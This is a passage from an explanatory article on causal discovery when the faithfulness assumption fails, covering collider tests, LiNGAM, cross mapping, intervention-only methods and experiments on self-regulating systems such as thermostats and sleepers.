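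Marx and colleagues prove that such a triple always contains a collider. They also adapt an existing algorithm, Grow and Shrink, which finds a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The original adds one variable at a time, so it would never connect the kicker's side to the goal. The adapted version also tries pairs, so it would find that the side matters once the goalkeeper's dive is in the set.

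The triple alone doesn't show which variable is the effect, but adding a fourth variable can. Suppose the log also records whether the kicker slipped. Neither player can foresee a slip, so it is unrelated to either player's choice of side, but it makes a goal less likely. Among kicks with the same dive and the same result, though, slipping is related to the kicker's side. The orientation rule of Marx and colleagues then identifies the goal as the common effect of the kick, the dive and the slip.

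They support the adapted algorithm with a proof. As evidence that tests can detect such patterns in data, they cite Sejdinovic and colleagues, who generated two variables that together determined the sign of a third. A standard test usually found no dependence in the pairs they checked, while a test of all three variables reliably found one. Testing triples requires many more checks, since a log with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. It would also miss the sleeper's triangle and any pattern that appears only when four variables are tested together.

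### Skipping the misleading test

An algorithm can also get the right answer by skipping the test that would have given a misleading result. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) prove in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that this can happen with an algorithm they designed to run fewer tests.

Their example has four variables, which could be stress, drinking, flu and sick days. In suitable units, stress raises drinking by 0.25, and stress and drinking each raise sick days by 0.5. Flu also raises sick days but is unrelated to stress and drinking. Among people with the same number of sick days and the same exposure to flu, those under less stress would tend to drink more, because something has to account for their sick days. This exactly offsets the real effect of stress on drinking, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Stress and drinking therefore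 look unrelated within this group, and an algorithm that tested for a relationship there would wrongly delete the arrow from stress to drinking.

The new algorithm first finds that drinking and flu are independent but become dependent given sick days. Sick days must therefore come after both, so the algorithm leaves sick days out when it checks whether stress and drinking are connected. It recovers everything that correct tests on a faithful distribution could reveal.

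The proof shows that the algorithm can succeed without faithfulness, but nobody has worked out exactly when it does. It still begins by testing every pair of variables without conditioning on anything, so for the sleeper it would find demands and sleep uncorrelated and delete the line between them, as PC does.

### The shape of the noise

The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses both the correlations in a log and the shape of the random noise, which correlations don't capture. Zhalama and colleagues note that methods of this type seem not to need the faithfulness assumption, because they instead make assumptions about the form of the effects and the noise.

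The sleeper shows how this works. In the wrong graph, Demands → Bedtime ← Sleep, the equation for bedtime is C = X + 0.5S + e₃. In the true model, S = e₁ + e₂ and C = X + e₁, so the leftover part of bedtime is

e₃ = C − X − 0.5S = 0.5(e₁ − e₂).

If the slips e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and their difference are independent, so e₃ looks like ordinary noise. Now suppose that each slip is always 12 minutes in one direction or the other:

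| Bedtime slip, e₁ | Sleep slip, e₂ | Sleep relative to average | Leftover in the wrong graph, e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +12 | +24 | 0 |
| +12 | −12 | 0 | +12 |
| −12 | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| −12 | −12 | −24 | 0 |

Sleep and the leftover are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent. The leftover is zero whenever sleep is unusual and 12 minutes whenever sleep is average. A variable's noise should not depend on its causes, so the analyst can reject the wrong graph. In the true graph, the leftovers are the slips, which are independent of the variable's causes.

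LiNGAM requires linear effects, no loops, no unmeasured common causes, and noise that isn't normally distributed in any variable, except at most one. Slips that are the sum of many small influences tend to be close to normal, and the closer they are, the more nights of data the analyst needs. If someone compensates without any slips, LiNGAM can't recover the structure. Lacerda and colleagues developed a related method that allows loops, but Kennaway points out that its conditions exclude any variable that accumulates another over time, as the output of his controller does.

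### Faster measurement and longer histories

Measurements taken more often than the regulator responds can reveal feedback. Suppose someone checks their bank balance every Friday and spends less after a bad week. Month-end balances may show almost no trace of an unexpected bill, but daily balances would show the drop and then the recovery as the person cuts spending.

Besides measuring fast enough, the analyst has to compare the right quantities. With Kennaway's simplest controller, the controlled variable is correlated with the change in output, not with the output itself. The instrument also has to be precise, because good control leaves only small errors to measure. In Kennaway's first simulation, the controlled variable typically varied by 0.043. Measuring it with random errors of 0.1 would reduce the size of its correlation with the change in output from 1 to about 0.4, or to about 0.04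 if the controller were ten times as fast.

Models with time lags use the order of events, which helps when effects arrive at different times. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that they still fail when an effect changes direction with a state that nobody records, such as hunger. The paper's suggested alternative is convergent cross mapping, a method that Sugihara and colleagues published in 2012. To test whether X affects Y, an analyst takes these steps:

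1. Describe each moment by the recent history of Y, such as its values today, yesterday and the day before.
2. Find other moments when Y had a similar history.
3. Use the values of X at those moments to estimate X now.
4. Check whether the estimates are accurate and improve as the record gets longer.

The method infers causes from their effects, which is possible because a variable's history contains information about whatever influenced it. It is based on a 1981 theorem by Floris Takens, which shows that the history of one variable is often enough to reconstruct the state of a whole system. For example, a record of when someone ate might serve as a proxy for their hunger.

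Takens's theorem concerns systems that follow fixed rules, so the method suits animal populations better than people whose days depend on phone calls and traffic. The method also needs a long record with little noise, in which similar situations recur. If one variable drives another too strongly, the two move together and the method can't show which is the cause. A well-regulated variable barely moves, so measurement noise can easily hide the traces of a disturbance.

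### Learning from interventions alone

Experiments can reveal structure that choices alone do not, as forced failures did for users with confirmation bias. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) learn the whole causal graph from experiments, without independence tests. They use hard interventions, which set a variable directly so that its usual causes no longer affect it. A gene knockout is a hard intervention, while a treatment that only makes the gene less active is a soft one.

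Intervention-immediacy faithfulness is the assumption that intervening on a variable A always changes the distribution of its most immediate children. B is a *most immediate child* of A if the arrow from A to B is the only directed path between them. The assumption must also hold when other interventions already hold some variables fixed, which removes those variables from the graph.

The assumption allows canceling paths, because a variable that A reaches by two paths is not a most immediate child. In a linear model, the assumption holds as long as no arrow has a coefficient of zero. A version with a threshold requires every coefficient to be at least λ in size. If coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a graph with ten arrows violates this version at most 10 percent of the time when λ is 0.01. With the same value of λ, strong faithfulness failed about 90 percent of the time in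 the sparse ten-variable networks of Uhler and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because λ applies to coefficients in the first case and to correlations in the second.

The procedure has two stages. The experimenter first intervenes on each variable alone and draws an arrow to everything that changes. Wherever arrows form a chain, the experimenter also adds an arrow from its start to its end. The second stage checks each arrow by holding fixed the other variables that could carry the effect, then intervening on the supposed cause. If the supposed effect doesn't change, the arrow goes. For the sleeper, the results would be:

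| Intervention | What else changes | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Set demands | bedtime | draws Demands → Bedtime |
| Set bedtime | sleep | draws Bedtime → Sleep, and adds Demands → Sleep to complete the chain |
| Set sleep | nothing | draws no arrow |
| Set demands with bedtime fixed | sleep | keeps Demands → Sleep |
| Set bedtime with demands fixed | sleep | keeps Bedtime → Sleep |

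All three true arrows survive. The fourth row is crucial because there the person cannot compensate. If demands affected sleep only through bedtime, the first stage would end with the same three arrows, but this test would remove Demands → Sleep.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each, using 1,000 observations per intervention. They counted missing, extra and reversed arrows as errors. When each intervention shifted its target by ten times the typical noise, and the experimenter could fix any number of variables, the method made about 4 errors per graph, fewer than either of two methods that rely on independence tests. When the shift was only as large as the noise, no method had a clear advantage.

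A second test used coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1 to make cancellation likely. The two comparison methods made 15 to 19 errors, and the new one made about 6 when interventions shifted their targets by five times the noise. This is weaker evidence about cancellation than it appears, because the coefficients averaged only 0.05 in absolute value, and a statistical test with 1,000 observations would often miss a correlation that small even if nothing canceled. None of the graphs had paths that canceled exactly.

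The method also misses the effects of actions chosen by perfectly mixed strategies. If an experimenter secretly told a penalty taker to shoot left every time, he would still score 79.6 percent of the time, because the goalkeeper would keep mixing his dives. Kick direction has only one causal path to scoring, so under the assumption, changing the direction should change the scoring rate, but it doesn't. Holding the goalkeeper's dive fixed would reveal the effect, but the procedure never runs that test because its first stage draws no arrow from kick to goal.

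For a log with ten variables, the full procedure could take 55 experiments. Mazaheri and colleagues assume no loops and no unmeasured common causes, and they acknowledge that hard interventions are impossible or unethical in much of social science. Soft interventions would need stronger assumptions, and most interventions available to a company or researcher are soft. For example, a person who is reminded to stay up until midnight can still go to bed early before a busy day.

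### When the system pushes back

An experimenter may be unable to set a variable that something else is controlling. In Kennaway's example, an experimenter tries to raise a thermostat's temperature by placing a candle beside it. If the candle alone would warm the thermostat by two degrees, and the furnace heats the whole room evenly, the thermostat's temperature stays at its setting and everything away from the candle ends up two degrees colder.

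As Kennaway explains, an experimenter who intervenes on a controlled variable either overwhelms the controller or adds another disturbance. The candle adds a disturbance. Sealing the thermostat in a box held at 10 degrees would overwhelm the controller, and the furnace would run at full power without warming the thermostat. This would show that the thermostat's temperature affects the furnace, but little about how the furnace behaves on an ordinary day.

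Researchers who run experiments on people face the same choice. If they try to shorten someone's sleep by waking them an hour early, the person may go to bed an hour earlier. They could enforce short nights in a laboratory, but then they would be observing someone who can no longer compensate. Similarly, smokers of cigarettes with very little nicotine in the tobacco mostly stopped compensating, unlike smokers of ordinary light cigarettes.

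Intervening on something other than the controlled variable usually works better. An experimenter can change the disturbance and watch for a response, as in the test for the controlled variable, or block the response and see what the disturbance does without it. Blocking the response reveals the hidden arrow, but it causes the harm that the person was trying to prevent.

### Matching the repair to the mechanism

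| What hides the structure | What helps | What does not help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compensation, as by the sleeper | blocking the response while the disturbance varies; noise that isn't normal; records of intermediate steps | conservative PC on three variables | joint experiments, and lost sleep for the people in them |
| Feedback, as in a thermostat | measuring faster than the response; disturbing the variable and watching what opposes the change | slow sampling; trying to set the controlled variable | precise instruments and close monitoring |
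| Effects that reverse with a hidden state | recording the state; cross mapping if the system is regular enough | adding time lags alone | long records with little noise |
| Fear that differs between groups | list experiments or other private ways to answer | a larger log of public statements | large samples, and danger to respondents if privacy fails |
| Pooling, where everyone acts alike | observing choices in private, or changing what the public action costs | any algorithm that uses only the public record | intrusion into private life |
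| Mixed strategies | recording the opponent's action and testing three variables together | testing pairs; intervening on one player alone | many more tests, and data on both players |
| Strategic use of a platform | randomizing recommendations and what users believe about the algorithm | more clicks under the same algorithm | worse recommendations during the experiment, and possibly deception |
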